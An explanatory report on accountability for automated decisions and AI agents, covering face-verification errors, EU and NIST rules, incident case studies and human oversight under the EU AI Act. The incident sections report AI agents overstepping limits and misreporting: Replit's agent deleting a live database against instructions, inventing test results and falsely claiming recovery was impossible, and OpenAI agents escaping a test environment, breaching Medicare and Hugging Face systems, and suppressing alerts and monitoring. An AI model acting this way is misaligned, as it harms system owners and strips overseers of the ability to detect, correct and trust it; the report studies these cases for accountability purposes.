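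Errors also affect some groups more than others. In a 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Algorithms have improved since, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that they still tend to perform worse on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, and that many perform worse on East Asian people.

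The two gaps need different remedies. NIST explains that false non-matches depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height can distort the face of someone very tall or very short. Better cameras and instructions would therefore help many people whom a selfie check wrongly refuses. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, and one cause is training data with too few faces from a particular group. In a one-to-one check, a high false match rate leaves members of that group less protected against a lookalike who has stolen their passport, but it doesn't cause refusals.

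Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to his account in 2021 after a series of failed face checks. Uber's app asked couriers for selfies to confirm that the account holder was the person working. He brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, with support from a drivers' union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. By then Manjang was working on the app again.

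Uber said that automated face verification did not cause the courier's temporary loss of access, and that its process included human review. The settlement ended his claim before the tribunal could test either statement. The tribunal therefore never decided whether the software worked less well for Black couriers, or what a platform must offer a worker whose face it fails to recognise. Another courier in the same position would have to bring a new claim, and would need Uber's error rates to prove a difference between groups.

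### Verifying one person and searching for many

The nurse's selfie check compares one face with one document. The same technology can compare one face with a database of thousands, to identify someone or check whether they are on a list. A false match in such a search can lead to an accusation against an innocent person, and the number of possible false matches grows with the size of the list.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Customers weren't trying to prove who they were, and most probably didn't know that the software was comparing their faces with a list. The Federation of American Scientists describes how staff confronted people because of bad matches, told some to leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company used poor photographs, trained its employees badly, and placed the system mainly in non-white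 neighbourhoods. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, said in its complaint that the system once produced more than 900 alerts in under a week for a single person on the list, at more than 130 stores across the country.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order that banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its stores for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them. The order showed that an American regulator can treat careless use of face recognition as an unfair business practice without a special law on the technology. Rite Aid agreed to the order but disputed the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The ban applies only to Rite Aid, and the order did not by itself set an acceptable error rate for other shops or compensate the people whom staff had wrongly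 confronted.

The EU AI Act regulates these two uses very differently. It classes remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database, as high-risk. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For remote identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate rules in the Act largely prohibit the police from identifying people this way in public in real time.

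The Act's high-risk entry for biometrics excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The exclusion would normally cover the nurse's selfie check, although a wrongful refusal could leave her without an account for her wages. It makes sense as a response to covert surveillance, because she knows the check is happening and has some control over it, but it is less convincing as a judgement about how much harm an error can do. Software that deactivates a courier after failed selfies could still count as high-risk, because the Act separately lists AI that makes decisions about ending someone's work.

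Data protection law also restricts the use of a person's face. Under the GDPR, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely is sensitive data, and the usual basis for a selfie check is the person's explicit consent. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception for biometric verification where the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed for the check. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Council's position keeps this exception and adds safeguards. A phone that stores and compares its owner's face data on the device is a good fit for the Commission's wording, much more so than a bank that collects selfies on its own server.

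This change could indirectly weaken the position of a refused person. Consent is valid only if people are free to say no, which pushes organisations to offer another way of proving identity, such as a visit to a branch. That alternative also helps anyone whose face the software cannot match. An organisation that no longer needs consent has less reason to keep offering the alternative.

### The European rule for banks from July 2027

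The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets common anti-money-laundering rules for banks, other financial firms and some other businesses. It applies from 10 July 2027, and its Article 76(5) deals directly with automated checks. A firm may use automated processes or AI systems to reach decisions if it meets three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the firm obtained for customer due diligence.
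- A person intervenes meaningfully, "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, when the firm accepts or refuses a customer, ends the relationship, or makes its checks stricter or lighter. This also covers one-off transactions for people who are not regular customers.
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

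The human intervention must concern accuracy, so it is not enough for an employee to confirm that the software followed its procedure. If the nurse's selfie failed, the employee should check whether she is the person in the passport. The condition also covers acceptances. Many online banks open accounts within minutes without an employee, and on a literal reading they will need a person to intervene in these decisions too. The article does not specify whether this must happen before the account opens or could happen shortly afterwards.

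Some harmful steps may fall outside this condition. A bank that blocks one payment from an existing account has not refused a one-off transaction in the regulation's sense, because the payment is part of a continuing relationship. Closing the account would clearly need human intervention. The two-day freeze in the fraud example is harder to classify, since a customer could argue that by locking her out of her money, the bank has stopped maintaining the relationship.

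Article 76 also permits firms to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they do not use it to make decisions that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes. A bank whose face check refuses one group far more often than others could therefore have a problem even if it applied the same threshold to everyone. The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference in refusal rates.

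The exception for reports of suspicion creates the largest gap. A firm must report a suspicion that arises because it could not complete its checks, and Article 73 forbids it to tell the customer that it has assessed her activity for suspicion or made a report. The secrecy is justified because a warning would let a real money launderer move the funds. But if the nurse's selfie fails twice and the bank suspects that the passport is stolen, the bank may refuse her without telling her about the suspicion. She can challenge the refusal, but not the report. If the suspicion was the main reason for the refusal, the bank can hardly explain the refusal fully without revealing it.

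The remaining protections do not depend on the nurse knowing what happened. The bank's compliance officer, a named person, must send the report to the authorities. Under Article 77, the bank must record what it considered, whether or not it reported her, and keep the data for five years after a refusal. A supervisor can therefore examine a mistake that she will never hear about, although nobody has to examine her case.

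The regulation would not have helped Manjang. It applies to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, not to delivery platforms checking their couriers, and it does not apply in Britain.

### What the American guidelines require

NIST's guidelines, published in final form in July 2025, are more precise than European law about how accurate an identity check must be. They cover people who use US government services online, so they do not bind private banks, but companies that sell identity checks often serve both government and private customers.

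The guidelines allow an automated check at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. The table applies the limits on wrongful rejections to 100,000 genuine applicants, assuming that everyone gets one attempt and that each service makes as many errors as the guidelines permit.

| Automated step | Highest permitted error rate | Genuine applicants stopped |
|---|---|---|
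| Checking the document | 10% of genuine documents rejected | 10,000 of 100,000 |
| Comparing the selfie with the document | 1% of genuine pairs rejected | 900 of the remaining 90,000 |
| Searching a database for the same face | 0.1% of searches wrongly find someone | About 89 of the remaining 89,100 |

The checks would stop about 11,000 genuine people, more than nine in ten of them at the document check. Real services may perform far better and allow several attempts. Even so, a scuffed driving licence or an unusual foreign passport may be a more common reason for refusal than a failed face match, although public debate concentrates on faces.

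The guidelines also require that the software perform no more than 25% worse for any group than for the population as a whole, and services must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect its performance. If 0.6% of all genuine users fail, for instance, no group may have a failure rate above 0.75%. The same limit applies to false matches, where it is much harder to meet, given that NIST found in 2019 that false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 or more. Services must have independent bodies test their algorithms periodically, must test them under conditions like those of actual use, and must publish the results.

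Under NIST's guidelines, a service must offer a way to complain that is easy to find and use, and must assess whether complaints are resolved. The guidelines also describe trusted referees, trained staff who can decide the cases of people who cannot pass the normal process, such as disabled or homeless people, or victims of identity theft. They recommend, but do not require, offering a referee after a failed selfie check. They require a manual review before refusal only when a database search appears to show that the applicant is already enrolled. Someone whose selfie does not match her passport is therefore not guaranteed that a person will compare the two.

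Mondaq's *NIST Releases Updated Draft Guidance for Federal Agencies' Use of AI* also describes requirements for AI in the 2024 draft. An organisation using AI in identity checks would have to disclose this, share information about training data and test results, and manage the risks under NIST's general AI framework. The final volume on identity checks requires services that use AI to follow the AI requirements in the guidelines' main volume. The information described in the draft goes to organisations that use the technology. It could help a government agency choose a supplier, but a refused applicant would not learn from it why her check failed.

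In the *Digital Identity Risk Management* part of its main volume, NIST tells agencies to consider the harm an identity system may cause as well as the fraud it prevents. An agency paying disaster relief might decide that a strict selfie check would keep out too many people who lost their documents in a flood. It could then change the check or add other controls, as long as it documented and justified the choice.

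### Can a person repair the error later?

Both Article 76(5) and the American guidelines rely on human help to correct some of the software's mistakes. This works only if the helper can learn something the software missed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition is often more accurate than people, and that its remaining errors occur in difficult cases. An employee who looks at the same blurred selfie and old passport photograph may judge them no better than the software did.

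The reviewer also has reason to expect fraud. If the 324 genuine people left after three attempts reach her queue together with 1,000 impostors whom the software correctly stopped, only about one case in four is genuine. If she sees only the two photographs and approves half of the genuine people and 5% of the impostors, 162 genuine people remain locked out and 50 impostors get accounts. Now suppose a video call and a second document let her recognise 95% of the genuine people. Only about 16 would remain locked out. These rates are invented, but the improvement comes from the extra evidence, since a person reviews the cases either way.

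Where the error occurs in the process also matters. If the nurse has married and changed her name, the database lookup may fail before the app asks for a selfie. If AI agents process her application, the failed lookup can lead to a high fraud score. An employee then sees what look like two independent warnings, though both come from the changed surname. The employee can correct this if they know where the error began and can accept a marriage certificate. NIST's rules require trusted referees to review evidence such as proof of a recent move or change of name when an applicant's details partly disagree with official records.

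Courts have also had to decide whether later human review is more than a formality. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, not failed selfie checks. Uber said that specialist staff in Kraków had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and required Uber to explain them.

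The ruling put the burden on Uber to show what its staff had done, which helps drivers who cannot see how the company handles their cases. It did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud, and an explanation did not by itself restore their accounts or lost earnings. The court did not say how long reviewers must spend on each case or what share of decisions they must overturn, so another company could still argue that its reviewers do more than Uber's did.

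A late correction may also fail to reach everyone who has the wrong information. Under Article 75 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, banks may share information about higher-risk customers in supervised partnerships. A bank must assess what it receives before using it to refuse someone, must record when information from a partnership contributed to a refusal, and may share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight. These rules make it less likely that a failed selfie check at one bank will lead other banks to refuse the same person. The GDPR also generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform those who received it. But the nurse has to discover the error before she can ask for a correction, and if the shared information concerns a suspicion, no bank may tell her about it.

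## What have incidents shown about who notices, who explains and who answers?

When a bank refuses an applicant, she knows about it, even if nobody tells her why. But when software changes records or enters another organisation's system, the people affected may not find out for weeks. Five incidents between 2012 and 2026, the oldest of which involved no AI agent, left enough public evidence to compare how people found out, whose records they relied on and who faced consequences.

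### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the automated order system at Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that traded shares for customers, had 212 small customer orders to process. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, later investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how the system sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and completed more than four million trades in 154 stocks. According to a passage of the SEC's order quoted by Courthouse News, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

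Knight Capital's system had permission to send orders, so the error was in the orders it sent. Staff noticed while it was happening but had no quick way to stop it. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case brief for law students, orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk but had not connected it to the order system, so orders continued even after the firm passed its own capital limits.

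Knight had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. Advisor.ca, a Canadian publication for financial advisers, reports that before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the order router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight answered for the incident as a company. In October 2013, more than 14 months later, the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million to settle charges under the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that limit the risks, including those of automated systems. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* also records a censure, a cease-and-desist order and an independent compliance consultant. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had itself pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the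 Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

Knight was easier to hold to account than the organisations in most later cases, for two reasons. The rule concerned the firm's controls, so the SEC did not have to establish which programmer had made a mistake or why. Each trade also had another party and passed through a market, so there was evidence outside Knight of what the software did.

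### Replit, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent also reportedly made up test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

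Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's permission in words, but its technical access to the database had not changed. In the terms used earlier, the agent's authorisation was wider than its delegated authority, and only its own processing of his instructions could keep it within that authority.

Lemkin noticed the loss himself and published screenshots of the conversation. According to SFist (2025), the agent's messages described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and attributed it to panic. These messages are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, as are any reasons a language model writes after the event. The agent's claim about recovery had also been false. The screenshots are better evidence of Lemkin's instructions, and Replit's confirmation is better evidence of what the agent did.

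Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted data from the live database and wrote that this should never have been possible. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, improve recovery, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he said staff had begun rolling out changes over the weekend. The press accounts mention no regulator or court. Lemkin was well known in the software business and had a large audience for his complaint, so his case does not show how quickly an ordinary customer would get the same response.

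### The Australian Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the best account of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it reached non-public files there. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

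Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare incident. OpenAI began a large review of its models' past activity after the Hugging Face breach in July, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

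The Australian prime minister's office learned of the health portal breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the remaining nine to pass the report upwards. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for its delay and said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Faster reporting by OpenAI could have saved about a month, but if the portal had detected the breach, the government would not have had to wait 83 days for OpenAI's email.

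The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, based on its review, no patient records. Services Australia could confirm for itself that the portal had a weakness, but the published account of what the agent did there came mainly from OpenAI, which had the logs and an interest in the findings.

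Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agent's dealings with other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. The tabled documents later described the failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. Marles may have been right about what the agent obtained, but an official who relies on early information from the company under investigation can easily reassure the public too soon.

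Albanese announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The investigation may produce a more independent account. The incident has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027. For now, the legal step most directly concerned with OpenAI's conduct is a California lawsuit that mentions the Australian breach.

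### A report to Spain's data protection agency, 2026

In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026), the agent altered personal data and viewed other people's invoices in an unnamed organisation's system. A person had chosen the target and started the agent, but the AEPD did not name that person or the AI model. It said that the use of a particular model did not mean that the provider's systems had failed or that anyone had built the tool for crime.

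This case differs from the other four because the agent may have done what its user wanted. Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (2026) quotes the data protection agency as calling the agent a third party's instrument. Blaming "the AI" would therefore overlook the person most obviously responsible, though the affected organisation may still have to explain how well it protected the data.

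The notification is the affected organisation's own account, which the agency warned it had not yet analysed. The agency has not published when the breach occurred or how long it took to discover. Under the GDPR, an organisation that holds personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the authority after it becomes aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The deadline does not limit how long an organisation may take to become aware. It also applies to the organisation that holds the data, so it would help little in a case like Medicare, where the company whose agent caused the breach knew about it weeks before the portal's owner did.

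Notification does not necessarily lead to a formal proceeding (AEPD, *Boletín Informativo Nº42*, 2026), and the agency had not announced one when it publicised this case.

### Hugging Face and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

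Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably caused it, according to its technical report of August 2026, and announced this publicly the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation in August, so the public does not depend entirely on OpenAI's account.

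The most significant legal step came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment before the attack. If he proves this, those signs will resemble Knight's 97 emails, though the SEC made its finding about Knight in a settled case and no court has yet tested Bonta's claims.

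OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have. OpenAI's reply does not address the allegation that it described its safeguards misleadingly. KPBS also reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

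The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when agents escaped the company's control, a figure that OpenAI itself gave to Bonta's office. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the lawsuit, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count differently, for example by treating misleading statements as separate violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders on testing and profits would probably matter more.

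A coalition of 15 states wants an explanation of the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. Her investigation concerns what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", not the attack on Hugging Face. She named neither the banks nor the other companies, and the investigation may end without charges.

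### The cases compared

In the table, discovery means that someone realised what had gone wrong, and notice means that the affected organisation or person learned of it. A record is independent if it comes from someone other than the organisation whose software acted.

| Case | Authority granted | Harm | Time to discovery | Time to notice | Independent record? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
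| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send customers' share orders to the market | Loss of over $460 million to the firm | Within the 45 minutes, after missed warnings | Knight itself bore the loss | Yes: the other side of each trade | $12 million settlement, censure and independent consultant |
| Replit, 2025 | Build software, but change nothing during the freeze | Loss of a live database, which the user later restored | Not published; the user posted about it on 18 July | The user found it himself | Partly: the user's screenshots | Refund offer and product changes |
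| Medicare portal, 2026 | Research medical spending | Access to non-public files, apparently without patient records | Up to 54 days, by OpenAI | 83 days to the email, 84 until staff saw it | Limited: the agency confirmed the weakness | Taskforce and forensic investigation |
| Spanish breach, 2026 | None from the organisation affected | Altered personal data and exposed invoices | Not published | Not published | The victim's account, which the agency had still to analyse | Analysis by the agency |
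| Hugging Face, 2026 | Complete a test in an isolated environment | Break-in at another company | Victim's disclosure 3 days after the attack; OpenAI's conclusion after 7 | The victim knew before OpenAI did | Yes: the victim and outside investigators | California's lawsuit and demands from 15 states |

Knight paid the largest penalty, although it had the shortest delay and mainly harmed itself. This is partly because its case is finished, while California had only just sued four months after the Hugging Face attack. Knight also operated under a rule that dealt specifically with the risks of automated trading. California is relying on much more general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it must persuade a court that they apply.

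### Three kinds of failure

These incidents involve failures that need different remedies. A system may take a permitted action that is wrong, act beyond its permission, or take an action that nobody can trace.

Knight's order system took an action that was permitted but wrong. An agent that freezes an honest customer's account under the bank's instructions would fail in the same way. A log of every step would help the bank reconstruct the error but would not prevent it, and Knight already had evidence it did not use. The useful questions are who decided how much the system could do before it had to stop, and whether anyone had connected that limit to the system. A cap on the total value of orders would have protected Knight before anyone understood the fault.

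Replit's agent exceeded its permission, and so did the agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. In the Replit case, one person gave the instructions, owned the data and suffered the loss, so he could say at once that the agent had gone too far. In the other two cases, OpenAI set the task but did not own the systems its agents entered. It could not have authorised access to Services Australia's non-public files, for example. OpenAI's lack of intent may matter to a court, but it does not settle whether the access was permitted. An organisation that sends an agent onto the internet therefore needs to consider the permission of every system owner the agent might encounter, as well as its own instructions.

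None of the five cases clearly involves an action that nobody could trace, partly because such actions are rarely reported. The Medicare breach was close to being such a case until August. Services Australia had not detected it, and if OpenAI had not searched its old records, probably nobody would have connected the agent with the portal. The Spanish organisation could describe what happened in its system, but the public account does not establish who was behind it.

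Tracing is even harder if an agent can interfere with monitoring, for example by switching off its own audit log. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Knight's software, by contrast, could not have removed four million trades from other firms' books.

The failures can also occur together. Suppose a bank's agent is allowed to freeze accounts but not to delete case notes. It might freeze an account wrongly and then delete the case note, and nobody could tell which agent did either. The bank would have to explain its limits on agents, its access controls and its records separately, because fixing one would not fix the other two. Liability law would determine who has to compensate the customer.

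### How far these cases apply elsewhere

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches involved agents under internal testing or research, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent bought by a bank will break into another organisation's system. They do show that a test can harm people outside it, and that the developer may be the last to find out. Accountability is also simpler in a test. OpenAI built, ran and supervised the agents, so it was both provider and deployer, whereas a bank and the company supplying its model could dispute which of them should explain a failure.

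Reported incidents are also not a representative sample of what goes wrong. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises that an automated system was involved, and has a reason or a duty to say so. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD (2026), received 4,494 breach notifications in the 12 months to June 2026, and only one case involving an AI agent had come to light by September. The agency acknowledges that this may not have been the first such attack in the country. A victim who sees only a successful login may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent was using the account.

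Companies that search harder will find more incidents. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its agents entering other organisations' systems, compared with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California. These counts do not show whose agents are more dangerous, because a loss of control need not involve entering another organisation's system, and the companies may have reviewed different numbers of runs with different care. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but nobody has published how many of them involved agents that could reach an outside system, so even an accurate count of incidents would not give a useful rate.

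California is using OpenAI's own admissions against it in a lawsuit, which may lead other companies to conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. That is a real drawback of the lawsuit, but OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had also been incomplete. According to KPBS, OpenAI gave the attorney general's office a higher figure than it had disclosed publicly or than outside researchers had found. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. The higher figure became public through the complaint two months later.

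## Can people oversee a system that acts faster than they can read?

In most of these incidents, people learned what the software had done only after it had finished. An organisation can instead have someone check an AI agent's actions as they happen, and from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require human oversight of some agents. But a reviewer can't read faster just because the agent acts faster. How much she can prevent depends on which actions she sees, what she can find out about each, and whether she can still change the result.

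### Reading 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a lender's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as requesting documents, changing records and sending refusals. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each action would take 16.7 hours a day, or slightly more than two full-time reviewers. Thirty seconds is enough time to read a summary but hardly enough to check a bank statement.

If software picks out 5% of the day's 2,000 actions for approval, the reviewer has 100 to read and finishes in 50 minutes. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 are harmful, the filter sends her 8 of them, and she catches half of those. She stops 4. The other 6 go through, 2 because the filter missed them and 4 with her approval.

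These figures are invented, but they suggest that the lender should spend its money on better review before a better filter. A perfect filter would send on all 10, and a reviewer who caught half would stop 5. A perfect reviewer with the existing filter would stop 8. Spending three minutes on each of the 100 cases would take the reviewer five hours, still less than a third of the time it takes to skim everything. The extra time would help only if she could open the documents the agent had used.

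### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
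- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The more an agent does before anyone can notice a mistake, the more the provider or deployer has to build in other ways of catching it. The Act has no scale of autonomy, so the provider has to judge how much more oversight an agent needs when, for example, it can send refusals as well as draft them.

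Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. A provider could instead have a person supervise the system with the power to stop it, but a stop button is of limited use when the system acts quickly. The lender's agent acts about once every 14 seconds over an eight-hour day, and Knight Capital's software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. The provider must also work out what a safe state is for a half-finished task. If the reviewer halts the agent after it has closed an application but before it has told the applicant, the applicant may not know that the application is closed.

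*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) argues that an agent fails Article 14 if no person has the power to stop it. That seems right, although this power depends on two parties. The provider must build a way to stop the agent, and Article 26 requires the deployer to give someone the authority to use it.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, and describes its views as "only preliminary". An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. An agent can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

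Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider could not avoid these duties by adding an employee to the process, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition on solely automated decisions.

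Under the draft, a provider also could not split the work among several agents and claim that each performs a minor task. If one agent collects a loan applicant's documents, another summarises them and a third recommends a refusal, the three count as a single high-risk system because their joint output influences the decision. An agent that only converts the applicant's files to a standard format could still qualify for an exemption if it were separable and did not shape the outcome. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption.

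The bank's fraud agent from the earlier example would probably not be high-risk. Annex III covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud, and it does not list account freezes. Article 14 might therefore not apply to an agent that cuts a customer off from her wages, even though it would apply to one that refuses someone a small loan. Data protection and anti-money-laundering law may still protect the customer whose account is frozen.

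Agents for general office work are also hard to classify, because the provider may never have intended a high-risk use. If an employer uses such an agent to screen job applications, Article 25 can make the employer responsible for the provider's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start with a complete list of the external actions an agent can take, since those actions determine which laws apply. An employer could use the same list to see that an agent sold for managing a calendar can also send rejection emails.

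### What deployers must do, and from when

An organisation that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident immediately.

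Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and organisations that use one to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

The Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer. The closest it comes to a limit is requiring that reviewers have the necessary "support". A lender that gave one trained employee all 2,000 actions to check could say that she had competence and authority, but it would struggle to show that she had the necessary support.

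These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Providers therefore have no official standard for human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will not move if the standards are late again.

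Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though different terms apply to systems for public authorities. Customers of a lender that bought an agent in November 2027 might therefore go without Article 14 protection for years. Providers often replace the underlying language model, so much depends on whether that counts as a significant change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour shifts during use and nobody can trace the shift.

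### Do people catch the errors in front of them?

Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that pointed out events. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. The students with the aid had become less likely to check the instruments.

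Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 46% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists did so 20% of the time.

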